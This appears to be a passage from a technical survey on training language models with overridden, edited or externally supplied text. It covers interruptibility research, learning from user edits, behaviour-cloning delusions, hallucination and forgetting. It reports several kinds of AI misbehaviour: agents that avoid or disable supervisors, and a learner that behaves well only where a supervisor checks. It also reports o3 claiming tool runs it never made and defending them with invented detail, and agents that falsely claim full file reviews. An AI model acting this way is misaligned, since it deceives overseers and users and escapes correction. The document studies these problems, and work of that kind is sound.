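*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis to almost any kind of override. The usual model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has states $s$, actions $a$, rewards $R(s,a)$, probabilities for the next state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. It assumes the environment carries out whatever action the agent picks. The paper's *modified-action Markov decision process* adds a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that the environment carries out action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$.

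The agent then has two policies. The *virtual policy* $\pi$ gives the actions it would take if left alone. The *empirical policy* $\dot\pi(a \mid s) = P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ gives the actions that actually occur, and these determine the rewards. The override can depend on the whole policy, for example if a supervisor tests the agent in a simulator before letting it act. The agent chooses without seeing whether an override will follow. *Discovering Agents* (2022) corrects Langlois and Everitt's diagram to make this explicit.

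Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route for a reward of 10 or a long route for a reward of 7. The short route passes a checkpoint, where the robot can continue and collect the 10 or stop and get nothing. A supervisor at the checkpoint makes it stop half the time. Nobody supervises the long route.

Many algorithms learn a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state, using the rule

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big],$$

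where $V(s')$ is the value of the state that follows. Without overrides, the usual ways to compute $V(s')$ lead to the same best policy. With overrides they can differ. The table sets $\gamma = 1$.

| Objective | How it values the checkpoint | Short route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | By the best action available there | 10 | Short |
| Virtual policy value | By the action the virtual policy picks | 10 | Short |
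| Empirical policy value | By the actions carried out there | 5 | Long |
| Reward maximization | By the total reward of whole runs | 5 | Long |

When the supervisor stops the robot, the log records "stop" with a reward of 0. This doesn't change the value of "go on", which has earned a reward of 10 every time the robot was allowed to do it. Bellman optimality takes the larger of the two values, so the supervisor has no effect on the result. The virtual policy also picks "go on", so it gives the same value. The empirical policy goes on only half the time, so its value is 5.

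All this depends on the log recording the executed action. If it instead recorded "go on" with a reward of 0 each time the supervisor stepped in, "go on" would average 5, and every objective would favour the long route.

### Avoiding the supervisor and getting past the supervisor

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a learner can respond to overrides. With an *adversarial state incentive*, it steers towards states where overrides are rarer or weaker, for example by taking the long route or disabling an off switch. With an *adversarial policy incentive*, it changes its policy so that the override doesn't happen, even though the supervisor is present.

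Suppose the checkpoint also has a third action, driving through slowly, which gives a reward of 8 and which the supervisor never blocks. A reward maximizer takes the short route and drives slowly, for 8. A learner that uses the empirical policy value compares the actions in the current state as if each would be carried out, so at the checkpoint it would pick "go on", worth 10, and the supervisor would block it half the time. Because the learner accounts for overrides in later states, it takes the long route instead, for 7. It has a state incentive but no policy incentive. Learners that use Bellman optimality or the virtual policy value have neither incentive, so they take the short route, try to go on, and average 5.

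Driving slowly may be what the supervisor wants, but the policy incentive becomes dangerous when the supervisor checks something the agent can fake. Langlois and Everitt built a small environment to test this. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. In simulation, the agent gets a reward of 0 for completing the task honestly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation, and if the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3.

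They trained four algorithms on it. Q-learning, which uses Bellman optimality, updates each value with the value of the best next action. Sarsa uses the value of the next action instead, and they tested two versions of it. The virtual version draws that action from the agent's own policy, and the empirical version uses the executed action. The fourth algorithm was an evolution strategy, which varies whole policies and keeps those that get more reward. Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its runs. The last column gives the average reward implied by the environment's rules.

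| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that behaved well both inside and outside the simulation would earn an average reward of 1.8. The evolution strategy earned more by behaving well only in the simulation, which the supervisor checks. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their very poor scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

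### Convergence, and why "on-policy" is a poor guide

Orseau and Armstrong had already proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa isn't. They also showed that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if each update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the executed one, which is how Virtual Sarsa works. Their proofs cover interruptions that temporarily replace the agent's policy with a fixed one.

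Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the values of the environment without overrides, whatever form the overrides take. Virtual Sarsa does too, if its policy gradually settles on the actions with the highest estimated values. Empirical Sarsa converges if its objective has a solution, but a solution doesn't always exist. In their counterexample, the override applies only when the policy picks a certain action with probability 1. That action is the best one if the policy sometimes picks another, but a bad one if the policy always picks it, so no policy is consistent with its own values.

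These proofs apply to agents that store a separate value for each state and action, not to neural networks. They also require the agent to keep carrying out every action in every state. If the supervisor at the checkpoint always stopped the robot, the robot would never observe the reward for "go on". Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the chance of an interruption approach certainty only gradually.

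An earlier paper, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), explained differences in how algorithms respond to having their actions overridden by whether they are on-policy or off-policy. In one of its small grid environments, a corridor cell has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent and holding it there until the episode ends, unless the agent first takes a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. In another, the agent can drink whisky for a reward of 5, after which most of its actions are random and it struggles to reach gold worth 50. Leike and colleagues expected off-policy algorithms to ignore both the interruption and the effects of the whisky, and on-policy algorithms to account for both.

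In Langlois and Everitt's versions of the two environments, Q-learning left the button alone and drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy pressed the button and avoided the whisky. But Virtual Sarsa, which is on-policy, behaved like Q-learning. "On-policy" means that an algorithm learns the value of the policy it is following, and an override makes that ambiguous, since the agent's choices follow one policy and its executed actions follow another. An algorithm can handle both environments correctly if the designer records the executed action when the interruption occurs and the chosen action after the whisky. (This works only if the override depends on nothing but the state and the policy's action probabilities there.)

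Language models are mostly trained with policy gradients, which descend from the older REINFORCE algorithm and don't fit any of the four objectives. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE on a choice between three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, with an override that favours whichever actions the policy makes unlikely. The value-learning algorithms put all their probability on the best action and earned −0.46, because the override then mostly avoided that action. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst action and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its probability almost evenly between the two better actions and earned −0.54, less than any other algorithm. Langlois and Everitt leave REINFORCE's general behaviour to future work.

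### Four ways to train on an edited draft

We can work out the simplest cases by hand. Suppose the train in the earlier draft, "The train leaves at nine, so arrive by half past eight", actually leaves at ten. The model writes "nine" with probability 0.9 and "ten" with probability 0.1, an editor always changes "nine" to "ten", and the finished text earns a reward of 1 if the departure time is right.

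A policy gradient multiplies the reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the recorded word. With a reward of 1, a recorded "ten" pushes the gap between the model's scores for "ten" and "nine" up by 0.9, and a recorded "nine" pushes it down by 0.1. Without an editor, only "ten" would earn a reward, and the average push would be $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$.

| Treatment | Average push towards "ten" | What the model learns |
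|---|---|---|
| Train on the edit as if the model had sampled it | 0.9 | To write what the editor writes |
| Credit the draft with the edit's reward | 0 | That either draft is fine |
| Use edit and draft as a preference pair | $\beta/2$ per edited draft, at the start | That "ten" is better than "nine" |
| Mask the edit and train on what follows | 0 | How to continue after "ten" |

(The size of the third figure depends on the DPO setting $\beta$, so only its sign is comparable with the others.)

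If the trainer treats the edited text as the model's own sample, the push toward "ten" is ten times as large as it would be without an editor, because "ten" now appears in every record, while the model writes it only one time in ten. The model learns to imitate the editor, with each edit weighted by its reward. That may be what the trainer wants, but the formula no longer gives the gradient of the model's own expected reward. If the trainer subtracts the average reward, as most methods do, and every edited text earns 1, the model learns nothing from these examples. An override that earns less than average does harm. For example, if a supervisor stops a forbidden but profitable action, the log shows a stop with a poor reward, and training makes the model less likely to stop by itself.

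Training on the model's draft with the reward given to the edited version produces the correct gradient for the model and editor as a team, because it treats the editor as part of the environment. With a perfect editor, the draft makes no difference to the reward, so the gradient is zero. If the editor missed one error in five, the gradient would be 0.018, a fifth of what it would be without an editor. A model trained this way does well only as long as someone corrects its output.

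Engineers who put safety filters on robots have the same difficulty. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that when a filter replaces an action, the executed action no longer depends on the policy, so the learner gets little information about how to avoid the next replacement. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call one form of this *action aliasing*: several unsafe actions map to one safe action, so the learner can't tell them apart by their results. They find that aliasing does more damage when the algorithm treats the filter as part of the policy than as part of the environment.

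One remedy that Markgraf and colleagues compare is to penalize the model for each edit. In the train example, deducting 0.5 per edit would bring the push back to 0.045. But the penalty also rewards the model for avoiding edits by any means, which is Langlois and Everitt's policy incentive. The model could write correct drafts or errors that the editor is unlikely to notice.

Treating the draft and the edited text as a preference pair requires no reward and assumes only that the edit improves on the draft. The two texts are identical up to the changed word, so training makes "ten" more likely and "nine" less likely after the same prefix. But if the editor leaves the ending alone, training can also teach the model something false. "Half past eight" then follows "ten" in the preferred text and "nine" in the rejected one, so the loss makes "half past eight" more likely after "ten", which is the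 wrong departure time for it. Training on the whole edited text as a sample has the same problem.

When the edit is masked, the model learns to continue from the correction but not to make it, as with a masked opening. Masking suits corrections the model can't be expected to make, such as a fact only the user knows. The model should then generate a new continuation after the edit, since the old ending was written to follow the word that was replaced.

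Leaving out edited examples can also bias training. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted histories is likely to skew what an agent learns.

### Learning from users' edits

People who use writing assistants regularly edit the output without being paid to label anything. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes CIPHER, a system that uses these edits without changing the model's weights. After each substantial edit, CIPHER prompts the language model to infer a preference that would explain the change, such as "bullet points, brief", and stores it with the document. For a new document, it finds the most similar earlier documents and adds their inferred preferences to the prompt.

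The experiments ran CIPHER for 200 rounds each of summarizing documents and writing emails, with GPT-4 playing a user whose preferences depended on the kind of document. The measure of editing was the number of tokens the user inserted, deleted or replaced. CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. A version that inferred one preference for all documents from the early edits increased editing of summaries from about 48,000 tokens to 65,000. An edit shows what the user wanted in one situation, and the learner has to work out where else that preference applies.

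In a small test with people, three participants edited 20 texts, following preferences that Gao and colleagues gave them. They made about twice as many changes to CIPHER's texts as to texts from a system that had been given the preferences.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, fine-tune the model instead. They compare, in theory, using edits as supervised targets, using them as preference pairs, and using the amount of editing as a penalty in reinforcement learning. The weakness of supervised targets is that users often improve a draft only partway. Suppose that a user turns any draft into the ideal answer with probability at least $g$. Misra and colleagues prove that one round of editing shrinks the distance between the model's distribution and the ideal one to at most $1-g$ times what it was. A model that imitates the edits perfectly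 ends up at this reduced distance. At most 10% of the original distance remains when $g = 0.9$, but as much as 80% can remain when $g = 0.2$, however many edits the developer collects.

Preference pairs don't have this limit, but they need another assumption. If $q(y' \mid x, y)$ is the chance that a user changes $y$ into $y'$, and $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy, then

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}.$$

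If the ideal policy is four times as likely to write text B as text A, users must be four times as likely to change A into B as B into A. The pairs must also cover the possible answers well enough, as Song and colleagues found for DPO in general. Learning from how much users edit works best when the starting model already writes good answers fairly often and the amount of editing is simple to predict.

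The experiments tested supervised targets and preference pairs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a larger model simulating the user. A thorough user edited responses to fit every preference on a list, while a partial user edited them to fit a random few. The user at test time was always thorough. The table gives the amount of editing relative to the length of the response, so lower is better.

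| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edits as targets | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, supervised targets improved summaries much more when the edits were thorough, and preference pairs gave the same result for emails with either user. But the theory doesn't explain why preference pairs made summaries worse than no training when the edits were thorough. Models trained with DPO, alone or with the supervised loss, tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and Misra and colleagues had to trim the repetitions before scoring. Combining the losses worked far better for summaries. Razin and colleagues also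 found that a supervised loss on the preferred answer prevented damage from DPO, so it may have done the same here. But the combination barely helped for emails with partial edits.

### Correcting one step

An edit to a long piece of reasoning raises the problem of the stale ending in its most serious form, because everything after a wrong step may depend on it. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, keep the text before the error, replace the wrong step, and let the model continue from there. The editor is the model itself, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with a reference solution to help it:

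1. The model tries a hard mathematics problem and fails.
2. It compares its attempt with the reference solution and finds the first wrong step.
3. It writes a single replacement step. Yang and colleagues discard any replacement that contains the final answer.
4. It continues from the replacement without seeing the reference solution.

On 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row, it succeeded 0.07% of the time when it continued from the original error. Starting again from just before the error did no better, so the model usually made the same mistake or another one. With the replacement step, success rose to 1.56%, and the model solved 80 of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 29 when it continued from the error. Most of the benefit came from the reference solution, since the model succeeded 0.17% of the time when it had to correct itself without one.

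Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on these corrected attempts and varied which parts served as targets. They measured the results on 235 problems.

| Targets | Problems solved at least once | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the error, and the correction | 202 | 7.71% |
| The same, including corrections that never led to a right answer | 196 | 5.06% |
| The correction only | 162 | 2.87% |
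| Text before the error, the correction and a correct continuation | 111 | 2.31% |

They explain that training on the text before the error, which the model itself wrote, matters because the correction is useful only after that text. Otherwise, fine-tuning could lead the model to begin differently and make other mistakes. Training on the continuation did the most harm, although the model wrote that too and it reached the right answer. They suggest that copying one successful ending leaves the model fewer others to explore. Setlur and colleagues succeeded by masking the opening and training on the continuation, but they used reinforcement learning, which compares many continuations instead of copying one.

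The fine-tuned model then went through ordinary reinforcement learning. The table shows its scores averaged over four sets of competition problems published after the original model.

| Before reinforcement learning | Average after it | Accuracy on the training problems |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.0 | 13.5 |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Fine-tuning on whole solutions the model rewrote | 28.7 | 23.2 |
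| Fine-tuning on single corrections | 34.9 | 28.8 |

Without further training the model averaged 25.1, so fine-tuning on the reference solutions left it worse even after reinforcement learning. Single corrections more than doubled accuracy on the training problems compared with reinforcement learning alone, but added only 3 points on new ones. A correction is usually under 200 tokens in an attempt of about 7,000, so the model had sampled nearly all of the text it trained on, and it gave these attempts a higher probability than either the rewritten or the reference solutions. Yang and colleagues found that the more probable the training text, the better the fine-tuned model did, though they note that this correlation doesn't prove causation.

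## Imitating an author who knew or did things the model did not

Yang and colleagues gave their model a reference solution when it wrote its corrections, then trained it on the corrections without the solution. The training text therefore left out something its author had seen. Most human writing also leaves out things the author knew or did. A doctor writes down a diagnosis after examining the patient, and a programmer writes "the tests pass" after running them. More data or a larger model can reduce copying errors and the further errors they lead to, but a model that copies the text perfectly still lacks what the author knew.

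### A prize, a frog and two boxes

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. Someone tells an expert where it is, and the expert opens that box. A model trains on many records of this. Each record shows which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert was told.

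Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box opened. Anyone who sees the expert open box 1 can work out where the prize was:

$$P(\theta{=}1 \mid a{=}1) = \frac{P(a{=}1 \mid \theta{=}1)\,P(\theta{=}1)}{\sum_{\theta} P(a{=}1 \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)} = \frac{1 \times \frac12}{1 \times \frac12 + 0 \times \frac12} = 1.$$

When the model chooses a box itself, it picks at random, because the expert in the records opens each box half the time. Its choice then becomes part of its input, and the same calculation predicts a prize with certainty. But the model gets the frog half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion, because the model has treated its own action as evidence about the world.

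The formula *conditions* on the action, which is correct when the person who chose it knew $\theta$. The model's choice didn't depend on $\theta$, so the correct operation is *intervening*, written $do(a)$. Intervening drops the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, which leaves $P(\theta{=}1 \mid do(a{=}1)) = \frac12$. The model can still learn from the effects of its action, such as what it finds in the opened box, but not from the fact that it chose the action.

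Repeated choices make the error worse. Ortega and colleagues simulate five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that pay out 25% of the time. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Each time the model plays a machine, conditioning on that choice multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, relative to any one of the others, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A win then multiplies the odds by 3, and a loss divides them by 3.

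| Result of playing a machine | Odds after conditioning | Odds after intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Win | × 18 | × 3 |
| Loss | × 2 | ÷ 3 |

With conditioning, even a loss makes the model more confident in the machine it chose. In one run of 20 rounds, it played the same wrong machine 19 times and won 5 times. In a second run it mostly played another wrong machine, and in the third it found the best one. With intervening, the model played the best machine in at least four of the last five rounds in all three runs.

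Each token a language model writes is an action that becomes part of the text it continues. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model then continues a text that names Maxwell as the author. People who write such sentences have usually looked up the name, so the likely continuation treats the guess as settled. The effect is weaker when the rest of the text reveals more about who wrote the paper, and a model given the title page doesn't need to guess.

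### Removing the delusion

Ortega and colleagues address this with *counterfactual teaching*. The model predicts which box the expert would open, then chooses one itself. The expert, who knows where the prize is, names the box they would have opened, and the loss compares the model's prediction with that answer. The run continues from the model's choice, so the model learns to predict in a setting where its own past choices carry no information about the prize.

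The procedure resembles DAgger, in which the author labels states that the learner reaches. But DAgger helps less as the learner gets better at copying the author, while the bias from hidden information remains no matter how good the model is or how much data it has.

This method works only if the expert is present during training and knows the hidden fact. Recordings aren't enough, even if they contain every possible sequence. If the recorded expert opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what happens next. A recording that begins with box 2 doesn't help, because it comes from a case where the prize was in box 2. Ortega and colleagues leave open the problem of learning from recordings alone.

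Douglas and colleagues show that a model does not need the expert if it can act and then train on the results. In the box example, half of the model's own records would end with a frog, and a model trained on them would predict a prize half the time. They prove that repeated retraining removes the delusion in the limit, and small experiments with simple games support this. But the records have to include real outcomes. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model retrained on a corpus full of its own text only confirms its errors.

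The hidden fact can also be how skilled the author was. In Douglas and colleagues' card game, a player picks hearts or diamonds three times. Three diamonds always win, any other sequence that starts with diamonds loses, and a sequence that starts with hearts wins half the time. Players who choose at random therefore win only a quarter of the games they start with diamonds. A model that copies the winners starts with diamonds only a third of the time, even though it would then pick diamonds twice more and win. Each round of retraining on its own wins doubles the odds that it starts with diamonds, from 1:2 to 1:1 and then 2:1.

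### Facts the author knew

Leo Gao's essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* applies the same reasoning to knowledge. A well-informed person rarely needs to ask questions, and a model that copies this person produces questions just as rarely, although it has less information. It has to fill the gaps with guesses, which it words as confidently as someone who knew the answers, and nothing in the output marks them as guesses.

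In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that fine-tuning a model on correct answers can teach it to make things up if it doesn't already know those answers. Suppose a training example pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". If the model learned this fact in its first training, the example teaches it to report what it knows; otherwise, it teaches the model to answer without knowing. Schulman predicted the same problem for small models trained on ChatGPT's answers.

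In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia questions and changed only the target answers. When every target was the true answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the target for unfamiliar questions was "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" targets were assigned at random, the model gave that answer about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions. The targets for unfamiliar training examples therefore caused the model's behaviour on unfamiliar test questions, which is close to what Schulman had claimed.

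Rewards can teach a model to guess without any demonstrations. Kang and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with a reward of 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also earned −3, a guess could never do worse, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When "I don't know" earned 0, guessing had a higher expected reward only if the guess was more than 60% likely to be right, and the model increasingly abstained. Vempala argues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary post-training penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error. A finished assistant may therefore have learned to guess from demonstrations or from rewards, and its answers alone don't show which.

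Training a model on facts it doesn't know can also make it worse at recalling facts it does. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Google model, PaLM 2-S, on questions sorted by whether it could already answer them. It learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. A model trained only on unknown facts still answered 95.6% of the best-known test questions correctly when training stopped at the best point, before it had learned most of the new answers, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. A model trained only on well-known facts stayed above 98% throughout.

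This result doesn't by itself support Schulman, whose argument concerns questions the model could never answer. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, traced most of the damage to new facts interfering with similar old ones. They taught a model which countries many invented places belonged to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. With a million new facts, accuracy on known places fell by 39 points for the realistic names and by no more than 4 for the codes. If training on unknown facts simply taught a habit of guessing, both kinds should have done equal harm. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding, that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

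Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model previously answered the question correctly. Their evidence against the guessing account therefore applies to facts the model has lost and does not affect Kang and colleagues' result.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on ordinary assistant data. They split human-written answers into single claims and asked Qwen3-4B five questions about each claim before training it. A claim counted as known if the model's answers supported it often enough and rarely contradicted it. They then built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied the share of claims in the answers that were known. The table shows how the trained models did when asked to write biographies of 500 people.

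| Known claims in training answers | Refusals | Correct claims | Share of claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three training sets contained the same number of refusals, yet one trained model refused 4 times and another refused 214 times. This fits Kang and colleagues' account well. Once the answers contain no unknown claims, refusals are the main remaining examples of how to respond to an unfamiliar subject. Part of the gain in accuracy comes from declining the hardest biographies, and the model also states fewer correct facts. Average answer length also differed across the three sets, from 12.6 to 16.5 claims, and the test covers only one model and one dataset.

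Training a model on its own answers does not necessarily solve the problem, because those answers can include guesses. When Becker and colleagues replaced the human answers to factual prompts with the untrained model's own, 34.0% of the claims in the trained model's biographies were correct, compared with 36.0% after training on the human answers. Removing claims unknown to the model from the human answers raised the figure to 56.2%, but the model also refused more questions that had an answer.

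### Actions the author took

A person who writes "I ran the code" has usually run it, and the numbers that follow are usually the real output. A model can write the same sentence without running anything, and if it then continues as the author would have, it has to invent the output.

In April 2025, the research group Transluce reported on its tests of a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run code. In one conversation, it said it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users questioned such claims, it often defended them by making up more details.

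Transluce proposed several causes. One was the ordinary tendency of language models to make things up, which could include imitation of human authors. Others had nothing to do with imitation:

- Human raters can't easily check whether a model used a tool, so training may reward a convincing claim.
- The model may go along with a user who assumes that it can run code.
- It had probably trained with tools that were missing in the test.
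- Rewards for correct final answers give it no reason to admit that it can't solve a problem.
- The software removes the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asks how it got an answer, it can no longer see.

The last of these is the two-box problem again, with the model in both roles. When it wrote the earlier turn, the model had information that it lacks when it writes the later one. Transluce offered all of these as hypotheses and did not retrain the model to distinguish between them.

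Some of o3's fabrications look more like imitation of human writing than behavior learned from rewards. For example, it told a user that it had spent an afternoon reading documents it had processed in seconds. A person could truthfully say this, but nobody would believe it from a chatbot. Even so, a grader that rewards signs of effort could have encouraged such claims.

More recent models still misreport their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models file-review tasks, such as a security audit, whose files all fit in the model's context. They checked each final report against the log of what the model had opened, and counted a file as opened if the log showed even one line that appeared in no other file. The last two columns below are shares of the incomplete reviews.

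| Model | Reviews that missed files | Claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% |
| All twelve models | 68% | 53% | 28% |

Models that falsely claimed a full review missed deliberately planted faults about 1.8 times as often as models that had opened every file.

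Hidden information is a poor explanation here because the log of opened files was in the model's context, which gave it what it needed to report correctly. The model may have copied the form of human review reports, whose writers had read the files, or it may have learned from graders who reward work that looks finished. Smyth and colleagues measured the reports but did not test what caused them.

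Two other 2026 studies come closer to identifying a cause, and both trace it partly to the software around the model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs in which 13 mostly older models reached a substantively wrong result. The rate of invented tool use ranged from 0% to 42.5%. Among the commercial models, 469 of these runs contained no tool call, and in 462 of those the model had written a tool request and a final answer in a single response. The software accepted the final answer without running the tool, so the answer gave the result the model expected. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with the model's standard tool interface. The two-box argument implies that a model would write the expected result as if the tool had run, but the study establishes only that the combination of model and software produced this behavior.

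*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examined what models do when a tool runs but fails. Depending on the prompt, models stated a value the tool had not returned, or invented a reason for not giving one, in 10–25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response indicated that it had failed. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named failure as a possible state cut the rate about tenfold. Whatever they had learned in training, these models mostly reported failure honestly when the tool's response or the prompt mentioned it.

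### Another assistant's name

"I am ChatGPT, made by OpenAI" is true when ChatGPT writes it. A different model that trains on the sentence learns to output a false statement, because "I" then refers to that model.

*Just Ask* (2026) questioned 41 models and found that 11 (26.8%) named a developer other than their own. Five claimed to come from OpenAI, four from DeepSeek and four from Anthropic, with some models claiming more than one. In *STEMMA* (2026), which used prompts designed to make models misidentify themselves, most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These rates describe models under pressure and may overstate how often ordinary users see the error. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) also counts subtler cases, such as a model linking to another company's documentation or claiming another model's abilities.

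*Just Ask* suggests that text from the best-known laboratories dominates the data used for fine-tuning. The pattern is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that a developer trained on a competitor's answers. The web is full of conversations with ChatGPT, so a model could learn the name in pretraining. A developer that starts from another company's published weights would get the same result. And a model that gives different names under different prompts may be guessing the most famous assistant. To identify the cause, a researcher would have to train the same model on the same answers with and without the other assistant's name, as Kang and colleagues did with "I don't know".

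## Forgetting and generalization with own and supplied data

Training a language model on text it did not generate can change abilities unrelated to that text. A model that learns to answer chemistry questions may get worse at following instructions or writing code, a loss researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. It may also fail to apply what it has learned when a problem changes slightly. Both problems are often less severe when a model trains on its own fresh samples, but researchers disagree about why.

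### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They used reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning on supplied answers, tried dozens of settings for each, and compared models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially. When models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were trained with supervised fine-tuning, gains on the new task also came with lower scores on unrelated benchmarks.

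They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under any training method. The best was the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, averaged over prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

A developer can compute the divergence between the starting model and the trained model without any data from the old tasks. The starting model is the first argument, so the divergence is large when training has made the model's former answers improbable.

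To test whether KL divergence predicts forgetting across hundreds of runs, they used a small image-recognition network. It had learned to recognize clothing and to show whether a handwritten digit is odd or even by naming any digit of the right kind. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71% in the language models. In the small network, the KL divergence in the other direction, with the trained model first, explained 93%, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%.

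A small example shows why training a model on its own samples keeps it close to its starting point. Suppose the model answers a question with A 40% of the time, B 10% and C 50%, and both A and B are correct. The table compares three ways to make it correct 99% of the time.

| Training text | Final chances of A, B, C | KL, starting model first |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own correct answers | 79.2%, 19.8%, 1% | 1.61 |
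| An author who always writes A | 98%, 1%, 1% | 1.83 |
| An author who always writes B | 1%, 98%, 1% | 3.20 |

Training on its own correct answers keeps A four times as likely as B. An author's text also brings the author's preferences among correct answers, and these can be far from the model's. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) gives the general formula. If the starting model is right with probability $z$, the extra divergence over a model that is right equally often but keeps the old preferences is

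$$z\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^+ \,\|\, B^+) + (1-z)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^- \,\|\, B^-),$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the starting model's distributions over right and wrong answers, and $B^+$ and $B^-$ are the trained model's. For the author who always writes B, this comes to 1.59, the difference between the first and last rows.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting model. The proof uses a distance measure that takes the trained model as its first argument, and it requires a condition that neural networks generally don't meet. They also computed the labels that would make the small network always right while changing it as little as possible. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, and training on answers from a model that had been through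 reinforcement learning caused about as much as reinforcement learning did. On this account, supplied text is harmless if its distribution is close enough to the model's.

### Fresh samples or negative examples?

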